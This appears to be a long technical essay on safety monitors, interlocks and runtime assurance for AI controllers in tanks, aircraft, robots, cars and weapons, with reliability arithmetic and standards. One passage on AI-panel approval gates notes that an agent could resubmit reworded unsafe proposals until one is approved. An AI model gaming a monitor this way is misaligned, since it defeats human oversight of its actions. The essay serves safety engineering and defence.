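The responses to two hazards can also conflict. A reactor may need more coolant to prevent overheating and less liquid to prevent an overflow, so somebody has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority. Some systems, such as a weapon in combat, may have no safe state.

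A shield checks each action the AI proposes and blocks any that would take the plant out of the recoverable set. The AI can then propose another. On the small tank, the shield would block the AI from opening the second inlet while the first is open.

| | Switching | Barrier function | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Rare but abrupt; the AI loses all control | Frequent but gentle near the limit | One action at a time, repeated if the AI keeps proposing it |
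| What engineers have to model | How the plant behaves under the backup, and how far the AI can move it between checks | How every command changes the plant near the limit | Where each action leads |
| When no safe action remains | The backup starts too late | The inequality has no solution | The shield blocks everything, but the plant may keep moving |

All three methods depend on a model of the plant, but the barrier function typically needs the most detailed one. The trip's 1.15 metres allowed for the worst possible valve, while the filter relied on the valve cutting the flow evenly. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a barrier function keeps a disturbed plant only within a relaxed version of the safe region, so the limit needs its own margin. Filters can also cause problems even when the plant stays within the limit. *Control Barrier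 Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases in which the filtered plant gets stuck at an unintended resting point or cycles endlessly.

A filter that lets the AI work close to the limit every day operates almost continuously, so the depot has to judge it by its dangerous failures per hour. The depot would be prudent to treat the filter as part of the control system and keep a separate trip behind it. The filter would reduce the number of demands on the trip, but the trip would still need its 1.15 metres, so the depot would lose most of the storage the filter gained.

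### Fighter aircraft

Runtime assurance is already in use, although with human pilots in control. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the American F-16 fighter in late 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rescued a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called on the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming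 in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s and that it contains no machine learning.

The hard part was deciding when to act. Fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose, and engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a "nuisance" (*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, 2025). To avoid nuisances, the designers made the system wait until after a human pilot would have pulled up. This leaves a narrow window for it to act before the aircraft reaches the edge of the recoverable set. If the system acts before that window, pilots have a reason to switch it off, as depot staff may do with a trip that keeps interrupting deliveries.

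The rescues are good evidence that an automatic override can work in time. Estimating the probability of failure on demand would also require a count of the crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't. Conditions also favour Auto GCAS, because engineers know how an F-16 flies and the terrain is fixed.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their software repeatedly predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would keep the jet within its limits. The pilot's commands pass through almost unchanged when the jet is far from any limit. As it gets closer, the software blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, which has full control at the limit. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the team reports that the system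 succeeded on all 14 test points.

The software limited the g-force by capping the command. In the team's simplified equations, this makes it impossible to exceed the limit, but in flight the measured force went over by fractions of a g, which the team attributes to lag in the aircraft's actuators. An engineer could allow for this small excess by setting the cap lower, but could not have predicted it from the equations.

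### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems around neural networks on two real machines. In each, the AI and the safety software shared one chip, and a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines) kept them apart. Sharing a chip saves space and power, but a fault in the chip or the hypervisor could disable both.

One machine balanced a pole on the end of a rotating arm. Every two milliseconds, the monitor combined the angles and speeds of the pole and arm into an index. The backup controller could restore the balance if the index was below 1. After a strong push, the monitor switched to the backup, and it returned control to the neural network only once the index had fallen to 0.1. Without a gap between the thresholds for switching to the backup and switching back, control could flip rapidly between the two controllers.

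The Simplex argument requires the monitor to predict where the next command would take the pole, but the team's monitor checked only where the pole already was, because time and computing resources were tight. The team relied on their estimate of the recoverable set being much smaller than the true set, and the omission caused no failure in their experiments. But this replaces part of the proof with a margin of unknown size. Timing also left little slack, as the slowest exchange with the neural network in 10,000 samples took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

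The other machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. A laser scanner measured distances ten times a second. As obstacles came closer, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stopped the rover. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. At its top speed of about 3 metres a second, the rover can travel about 30 centimetres before it starts to brake.

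The team kept the side zones small to avoid false stops in the narrow corridor, and thought them wide enough partly because the neural network could not command more than 1 metre a second. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's output. The rover weaved more, but the monitor limited its speed and it reached the end. The attack had still removed part of the reason for thinking the side zones wide enough, much as the second inlet did for the trip. The published results are mostly sample runs, which show that the mechanism can work but don't give a failure rate.

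### Letting the monitor use machine learning

A simple monitor often stops a machine unnecessarily because it has so little information. A laser-based detector, for example, can detect an object near a car but not whether the object is in the car's lane. An AI could supply that information, but safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning outputs. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor can use some of these outputs without losing its safety guarantee.

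Their rule limits what a monitor may use, based on how information flows through the car's software. A monitor that guards against failures of the AI's obstacle detector may use the AI's lane detector, provided neither detector feeds the other. It may not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and its monitor. They leave the use of outputs that depend on the obstacle detector to later work.

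Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and scenario. They made the AI fail to detect a parked obstacle in every run.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| AI with a conventional monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| AI with a monitor that uses its lane detector | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

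The lane information removed most of the unnecessary stops, and no system hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, but ten runs are too few to reveal much about rare failures. In a separate simulator, the monitor sent information about the obstacle to the AI's planner so that the planner could choose another route. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. In the earlier tests, neither monitored system finished the course when the obstacle was in its lane.

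The guarantee covers only a failure of the obstacle detector alone. If the lane detector is also wrong, the monitor may dismiss an obstacle that is directly ahead. Suppose that, when both detectors fail, the lane fault alone causes an accident 20% of the time, the obstacle fault would cause one 90% of the time without a monitor, and the lane fault makes the monitor dismiss the obstacle half the time. By the paper's formula, the chance of an accident is then 92% with no monitor, 20% with the conventional monitor and 56% with the monitor that uses the lane detector.

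Safety therefore depends crucially on how often both detectors fail together. Bansal and colleagues call the detectors independent because neither feeds the other, but both use the same camera and laser data. Heavy rain could make both fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The paper assumes that the sensors work, the lane detector is correct and obstacles stand still. To rely on the method, a company would have to measure how often the detectors fail together on real roads.

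### Commands in words

A language-model agent may issue commands such as "open the second inlet" or "postpone the valve test". *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt ideas such as Simplex to these agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement can be enough, partly because nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail.

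This objection is weaker for a single physical hazard. Engineers can design the tank's trip from a list of the ways petrol can enter, without listing the agent's possible mistakes. An order to open an inlet eventually becomes a signal to a valve, and a shield can check that signal however the agent worded the order. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of such systems, recommends safety filters at this point, before any command reaches the equipment. It adds that researchers have barely analysed whether a plant stays stable when a language model changes the plant's operating mode.

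Postponing the valve test is harder to handle because no sensor crosses a limit, the harm may take months to appear, and no backup controller can make up for a missed test once the petrol arrives. Simplex needs a measurable state, a known response and a backup that still works, and many natural-language commands provide none of these. Developers have therefore tried checking the proposal itself.

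*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for checking the actions that language models propose in chemical plants. It separates the diagnosis from the action, because a model can correctly identify a loss of cooling and still recommend something dangerous. The model must submit its proposal as a structured record of the action, the evidence, its authority to act and a fallback, and the proposal then goes through five hard checks.

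| Check | Question for "open the second inlet" |
|---|---|
| Record | Is the proposal complete, and does it name a real valve? |
| Evidence | Is the level reading recent and trustworthy? |
| Hazard | Does the proposal take account of a possible overflow? |
| Admissibility | May this agent open this valve now, under the site's procedures? |
| Consequences | Does a simulation or rule predict an overflow within a set time? |

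A proposal that fails any check gets no score, so usefulness can't compensate for danger. The agent cannot widen its own authority by arguing that the situation requires it, or shorten the simulation to hide a delayed effect. Holding, verifying and escalating to a person are all valid actions.

ADMITBench is an offline test, so it doesn't stop anything in real time. It has profiles of two processes, a cooled reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues report no results for any model. Its verdicts also depend on the profile. If the simulation has only one inlet, the proposal to open another may pass the last check.

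*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a check between an AI agent and the system it changes, although for cloud computing rather than physical plants. A panel of two, four or seven AI models reviews each proposed change, with larger panels for riskier changes. The models come from different families and have different roles, some with a veto. A software gate carries out the change only if it receives valid signed votes. He and Yu tested the method on 500 synthetic scenarios, such as an agent deleting the only usable backup of a database.

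| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent, checking its own work | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel with one model in every seat | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel with one model in every seat used a small, fast model, so lack of diversity may not be the only reason it did poorly. Removing the diversity requirement from the full system is a fairer comparison, and it raised unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 6.9%. The 0.3% comes from 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times. He and Yu also simulated correlated errors. The panel approved 0.4% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0.25, close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families, and 8.4% when errors were perfectly correlated.

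He and Yu prove that no change gets past a correctly enforced gate without the required votes, but they don't claim to prove that the votes are right. Unlike a float switch, which responds only to the liquid level, voters might approve an unsafe proposal after it has been reworded. If an agent could submit 100 versions, each with an independent 0.3% chance of approval, at least one would get through about a quarter of the time.

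The panel's typical delay was 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. In the small tank, petrol rises about 20 centimetres in four seconds. The delay does no harm when the agent is trying to open a shut valve, because the tank stays in a safe state, but it could cause an overflow when the agent is trying to close an open one. A depot that used such a panel should require its approval to start a flow, but not to stop one unless stopping is itself hazardous.

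### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a research programme that aims to extend this kind of guarantee from single hazards to AI systems in general by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the small tank, the world model would be the equation for the level, the specification would be that petrol stays below the overflow level, and the verifier would check the 1.15 metres.

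The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. Suppose a verifier proves that the tank will overflow less than once in a million years if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits an inlet, an omission that would cause an overflow every ten years. The expected rate is then about one overflow in a thousand years, and a stronger proof would hardly change it.

Learned world models make the objection more serious. Yu's review, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions don't by themselves show that a world model is safe to use. An error in the model's observations, memory or dynamics can lead to an unsafe decision and then persist when the model updates itself. An AI that plans with such a model may also choose actions that are rare in the training data, where the predictions are least reliable. Zheng and colleagues, who favour explicit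 world models and a Simplex layer around AI in physical systems, warn against treating those models as unquestionable truth.

The 2024 proposal already addresses part of the objection. Its world model has to describe only the effects that matter to the specification, and should overestimate them where possible. It may also be several models or a probability distribution over models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) adds that researchers can now learn world models with a measurable error, and proposes agents that detect and correct deviations while they operate.

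This reply is convincing for the tank. The depot doesn't need to predict which inlets the AI will open if its model assumes that all of them are open. Engineers can ensure that the model holds by fitting a plate with a small hole in the pipe that feeds both inlets. If they size the hole for the highest pressure in the pipeline, the total flow stays below 0.5 cubic metres a second whatever the AI does, and the trip can stay at 1.15 metres. Nobody has a comparable bound on the effects of an agent that can write software, send messages and persuade an operator to open a valve by hand.

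## How much evidence is enough, and whether AI may perform the safety function

The fifth premise of the independent-safeguard argument is that the evidence supports the claimed reliability. Simple statistics show that testing cannot practically support some popular reliability claims.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a trip fails on each demand with probability p, independently of what happened on the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trip that only just misses its target should have little chance of getting through, so set that chance at 5%:

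(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so

n ≈ 3/p

After that many tests without a failure, the depot can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. By the same rule, 3/λ hours of running without a failure support a failure rate below λ per hour.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed | Time needed with one device |
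|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻² per demand | 300 demands | 12.5 days, at one test an hour |
| Below 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 4 months, at one test an hour |
| Below 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 3.4 years, at one test an hour |
| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours | 342 years |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

A depot can collect the evidence for SIL 2, the top row, and with effort for SIL 3. Aviation regulators commonly ask for the bottom row, 10⁻⁹ per hour, when a system's failure would destroy an aircraft. Running many copies at once accumulates hours faster, and 342 identical float switches supply three million hours in a year. But even 10,000 copies would need 34 years to support 10⁻⁹ per hour. If one of the 30,000 tests fails, the depot needs about 47,400 tests in total, with no further failures, to make the same claim.

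The tests also have to resemble real demands. Raising clean petrol to the sensor 300 times on mild afternoons provides little evidence about how it will behave with a frozen float in January. Learned perception makes this problem much worse, because large datasets often contain few independent cases. Suppose a company films 100 people for 300 frames each, and its detector finds the person in all 30,000 frames. If errors on frames of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the 30,000 by 1 + 299 × 0.5, leaving the equivalent of about 200 independent trials. These support an upper bound of about 1.5% on the miss rate, whereas treating all 30,000 frames as independent would give 0.01%.

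### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered three ways around this arithmetic: testing for longer, extrapolating from the rate at which faults appear as programmers fix them, and running several versions of the program together. They concluded that none of these can quantify the reliability of software that must fail less than about once in 10⁷ hours. Extra versions help only to the extent that they fail independently, and measuring how often they fail together takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

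Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), starting from Bayesian statistics. Someone who has no prior opinion of a program and has watched it run for t hours without failing should give it roughly even odds of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify modest confidence in the next thousand, and very little in the next million. They thought that combining test results with evidence about the design and the development process would help, but not enough to establish ultrahigh dependability, even if the program had it.

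Both papers predate modern AI, and they make the best case for interlocks. Testing can't show that an unverified controller meets a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but it can show that a trip works 99 times in 100. If two such trips in series failed independently, the chance of both failing on a demand would be 10⁻⁴. Testing them separately would take 600 tests, while testing the pair directly to that level would take 30,000. The saving depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which the 600 tests can't verify.

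### What prior evidence is worth

Engineers usually have some opinion of a trip's reliability before they test it. Suppose a proof of the trip's logic leaves them 90% sure that it fails on only one demand in 100,000. They assign the other 10% to a mistake in the specification that makes it fail on one demand in 100. They then run 300 tests without a failure. A faulty trip would have had about a 5% chance of passing them all, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.5%. The expected probability of failure on demand is now 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the 10⁻⁴ target with a hundredth of the testing they would have needed if they had started with no opinion.

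The 300 passes are evidence about the fault only if the tests could have exposed it. If the fault appears only when two inlets are open, and every test used one, the probability of a fault is still 10% and the expected failure probability is 10⁻³, about 16 times what the engineers calculated. They may not notice, because their calculation is the same whether or not the tests could have exposed the fault.

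A good service record can also mislead in this way. The Therac-20's record would have looked like solid evidence for reusing its software, but it showed only how the software performed with the interlocks in place.

### 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless cars have more operating experience with AI than any chemical plant. The cars are also a harder case than the tank, because they rely on the AI's own perception for much of the protection that a separate trip provides at the depot. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

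Luck can't explain a gap that large. If, for illustration, comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 1,080 over that distance, compared with about 194 for Waymo's cars. Chance might move a count of 194 by 27 either way, so the true reduction would lie between about 80% and 85%. The choice of comparison adds more uncertainty than the sample does, because people don't report every minor crash and the streets and hours are hard to match exactly. But the comparison would have to be badly wrong to erase the difference.

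The record is much weaker on deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the American rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. Waymo's entire record covers about that distance. To show 82% fewer deaths, it would need about 1.5 billion miles without a death.

Because the software is updated, those miles were driven by many versions, and only the latest is on the road. At the illustrative rate above, a new version as good as its predecessors would have about seven injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. If the company investigates at 13 or more, it will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and catch a version with twice the crash rate about two times in three. A new fault that kills somebody every 50 million miles on average would have an 82% chance of causing no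 deaths in those 10 million miles. The older miles still count as prior evidence for the parts of the software that didn't change, though the change may matter more than its developers think.

An average can also hide how the cars behave in particular situations. California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure, and driving more ordinary miles would not have revealed this problem.

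The same rule limits what the depot's operator can claim about the AI controller. A year in which the AI never drives the level up to the trip point supports only a claim of fewer than three demands a year. Claiming fewer than one a decade requires 30 years without a demand, or three years across ten similar tanks, with no significant change to the model during that time.

### The dispute over AI inside the safety function

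The tank is an easy case because a float can sense its hazard. Around a robot, the hazard is a person in the way, and simple sensors don't recognise people. A laser scanner, for example, detects only that something has entered the area. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* that such sensors can't tell a trained operator from an intruder, or normal work from a dangerous movement, so they stop the robot needlessly or miss real risks. On a public road, there may be no adequate simple sensor. The alternatives are then a learned safeguard, no safeguard, or leaving the machine switched off.

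Some engineers expect the burden of justification to shift from using AI to not using it. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, an October 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, one practitioner imagines having to defend a decision not to use AI when it would have prevented an accident. The practitioner adds that some colleagues think that moment will never come and others think it has already passed.

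By contrast, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can present invented data as fact. A small fixed network that finds people in camera images is very different from a language model and will not invent a plausible report. But it can miss a person, and the agencies' other warnings apply to it in full. Its accuracy can drift as conditions move away from the training data, and engineers may not be able to work out why it made an error. The agencies also tell operators to check whether an established technology would meet the need before they consider AI.

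Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the AI has authority to do. Suppose a laser scanner misses one person in 1,000, and a camera with a neural network misses one in 20. If the camera can only add stops, the pair does at least as well as the scanner alone, however bad the network is. If the camera can also cancel the scanner's stops as false alarms, and wrongly does so for one person in 20, the robot fails to stop for about one person in 20, roughly 50 times as often as with the scanner alone. Companies will be tempted to let the camera cancel stops because doing so saves money. Deciding what the AI may do is harder when there is no scanner to fall back on.

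### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469, the ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts applications into levels by how the AI relates to the safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The examples below apply the levels to the tank and the robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
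|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide what the system does | A neural network detects a person and stops the robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't decide | A network looks for signs that the laser scanner is wearing out |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then make decisions automatically | A language model drafts the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A model helps design a display of valve test results |
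| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The AI that fills the tank |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | An AI that answers customers' emails on a separate network |

The other axis is the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify other methods to cover the rest. Class III is AI for which engineers cannot identify enough methods to do so. One product may contain several classes. For example, the software libraries under a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely Class II or III.

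At levels A1 to C, existing standards are enough for Class I, but Class II needs additional requirements. According to the report, no adequate methods for Class III were known when it was published. At level D, ordinary safety practice applies to every class. This is the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

This complicates the independent-safeguard argument, because the depot's controller fits level C rather than level D, even though it is outside the trip. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives, as its example of level C, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and the controller does that. If the controller is a Class III model, a separate trip alone does not put it in the column where known methods apply. The depot must either control the AI's behaviour as well, for instance with a conventional limiter that stops filling at 14.2 metres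 on a separate gauge, or design the trip for the worst case, a demand at every delivery. At ten deliveries a week, that is 520 demands a year, so the depot would have to justify the trip by its dangerous failures per hour.

### Standards still in draft

TR 5469 describes options but imposes no requirements. ISO/IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, whose first part sets requirements for the same three uses of AI, alongside the existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, it also covers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Comments closed on 11 April 2026 on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described TS 22440 as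 a committee draft.

IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on part 1 of its third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's entry for it, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still lists the edition as in development. IEC registered the final draft of part 2, on hardware and systems, in May. The new edition will replace the one from 2010, and the 61508 Association expects it early in 2027 (*Standards Development*).

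On AI, the new edition mostly refers readers to other documents. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it allows a safety integrity level for the hardware that runs the software but offers nothing for the software itself. If the new edition is published on the date the 61508 Association gives and TS 22440 takes longer, the standard will refer engineers with a Class II detector to an unfinished specification.

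Narrower guidance tends to leave out the hard cases as well. CEN's (2022) guidance on machine learning in machinery excludes AI in safety sensors and in the safety-related parts of control systems. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) covers the risks of machine learning but not devices that use language models or other generative AI. IET notes that a British company can argue for safety from first principles where no recognised code exists, and recommends caution if the consequences could be severe. So AI in a safety function isn't generally illegal, but its developer has to make most of the safety argument without established guidance.

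### A person detector at a factory gate

In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) tried to build such an argument. Their bachelor's thesis, done with the Swedish research institute RISE, is a conceptual study, and nobody certified the product. They imagined a camera at the entrance to a hazardous industrial area and trained a neural network to classify people as authorised, unauthorised or unknown. The gate would open only for authorised people.

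They followed the same process as for a conventional safety product. They assessed the risks at the gate, chose measures to reduce them, and wrote requirements for the safety function. They used those to derive requirements for the AI and its training data, borrowing from a standard for AI in road vehicles because the machinery standards had no equivalent. Then they set out an assurance argument linking the evidence to the claim. It is useful to know that these steps work.

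The evidence is the weak part, because the best version reached its 97% accuracy on a small set of people in an unchanging setting. Accuracy also treats turning away an authorised worker, which is a nuisance, the same as admitting an unauthorised person, which is dangerous. If the system wrongly admitted 1% of unauthorised people and one of them tried the gate each day, it would make a dangerous error about every 100 days, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Performance level d, a common target for robot safeguards under the machinery standard ISO 13849, requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. That limit covers equipment failures and not mistakes in perception, but either can injure a person in front of the machine. Supporting even the 1% figure would require a test in which the system turned away all of 300 different unauthorised people.

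A network with fixed weights does the same arithmetic on the same image and should give the same answer each time. But the camera never captures the same image twice, and nobody can say beforehand which differences will affect the answer. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson are therefore only partly right to attribute the difficulty to the contrast between deterministic safety systems and probabilistic AI.

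### A "safety agent" beside the robot

Huang and colleagues use a language model only at the design stage, though their title suggests that it watches the robot and decides when to stop it. The model reads the machinery standard and helps turn it into a formula, which engineers then check. While the robot runs, fixed software applies the formula to distances that a neural network estimates from camera images. In TR 5469's terms, the language model is at level B and the network is at A1, so the network is harder to approve.

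The formula lets the robot continue while

d ≥ v × T + 1.5b

where d is the distance to the person, v is the greatest speed at which the two can approach each other, T is the time from capturing an image to sending the stop signal, and b is the robot's braking distance. If d is too small, the robot stops.

The formula is less conservative than it looks, because the extra half of the braking distance doesn't cover how far a person can walk while the robot slows down. Suppose a robot arm moving at 1 metre a second needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to brake, a person is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, and braking starts after a delay of 0.1 seconds. The formula gives a separation of 2.6 × 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.56 metres. But the gap closes by 0.26 metres during the delay, and while the arm brakes, it covers another 0.2 metres and the person walks 0.64. They therefore need to start 1.10 metres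 apart. With only 0.56 metres, they would meet while the arm was still moving at about 0.7 metres a second.

This is the familiar specification problem, here in a one-line formula. Engineers could catch the error, and Huang and colleagues do require engineering verification of the model's output.

Two computers run the perception and control in parallel, so that one can keep protecting people while the other restarts. This deals well with a crashed processor, but if both computers run the same network, they will both fail to recognise the same crouching worker. Egawa and Mariani list ways to make redundant AI channels differ, including separate teams, training data, labelling rules and kinds of sensor. Huang and colleagues fairly describe their prototype as a practical path toward performance level d, but they haven't shown that it reaches that level.

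### What a proof about a neural network proves

Testing samples a network's behaviour, while verification can cover every input in a region. Most of the networks that engineers verify consist of weighted sums and a simple operation called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with one input x and two ReLUs:

score = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)

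Suppose the specification requires a score above 0.75 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The quick method bounds each ReLU separately. Each can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, so the score is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both ReLUs to be at their maximum together, which can't happen. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, only the first ReLU is active and the score is at least 0.8. If x is below 0.5, only the second is active and the score is at least 0.9. The property therefore holds for every x in the range, including untested values.

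Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers use the quick bounds to discard most cases and split only when necessary.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers wanted to replace a lookup table of over two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes in the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both aircraft's speeds, and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no action. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. They also found a case where another network changed its previous advice in a way the specification forbade. Some of these checks took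 hours.

Tools have improved a great deal since. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, the leading tools now settle all or nearly all of the 186 standard ACAS Xu questions within a limit of about two minutes each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems, many with much larger networks. The tool α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021.

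Proving that the network advises a strong right turn does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on the sensors, how fast the aircraft turns and what the other aircraft does. The proof also does not always cover the program that runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed inputs that a verifier had certified but for which rounding in the computer's arithmetic made the real network give a different answer.

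### Pixels and people

ACAS Xu suits verification because its inputs have physical meanings. An engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as ranges of distance, angle and heading. A camera supplies brightness values, and the robot needs a neural network to interpret them because nobody can write down which combinations show a person.

Verifiers usually take one photograph that the network classifies correctly and prove that the answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, perhaps two steps on a scale of 256. For a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, the proof covers about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰ images, far more than any test could. But all of these images look the same to a person. If the worker takes one step to the left, or puts on a dark jacket over a white shirt, many pixels change by a hundred steps or more and the proof no longer applies.

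A network can also be stable but wrong. If it mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet, a verifier may prove that it will make the same mistake under every small change in brightness. Proving stability is still useful, especially against sensor noise and attackers who make tiny changes to an image.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network to produce runway images for any position and angle of the aircraft, then verified the two networks together. The combined system's inputs include the aircraft's position and angle, so the proof can be about the aircraft's position. However, the proof holds only for images that the second network can generate. A runway seen from one fixed camera is a fairly narrow subject. People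 are harder to model because they carry ladders, kneel behind crates and wear costumes. If the model left out people carrying ladders, the proof would still be valid but would not cover them.

To claim that its detector misses fewer than one person in a hundred, the company with the robot therefore needs about 300 independent encounters without a miss, with people chosen to represent those who will walk into the robot's path. It must repeat the test after any retraining that could change what the network recognises. If it wants a miss rate of one in 10,000, it should add a scanner or a fence rather than rely on the detector alone.

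## Weapons: arming safeguards, human authorisation and abort

An interlock on a storage tank or a robot can stop operation whenever there is doubt, and the owner loses only a delivery or an hour's work. A weapon is meant to cause harm, so its safeguards must allow an authorised attack and block everything else. The AI may send a command for exactly the action they exist to block.

### Always and never

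The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets out the requirement that an American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* calls this the "Always/Never" problem. Any switch that prevents an accidental detonation can also stick and prevent an authorised one. In the late 1950s, engineers at the weapons laboratory Sandia wanted an extra switch on missile warheads, but the Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable.

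A simple calculation supports the engineers. Suppose each switch wrongly lets current through in 1 of every 1,000 accidents and wrongly blocks 1 of every 1,000 authorised uses.

| Switches in series | Accidents in which current gets through | Authorised uses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 333 |

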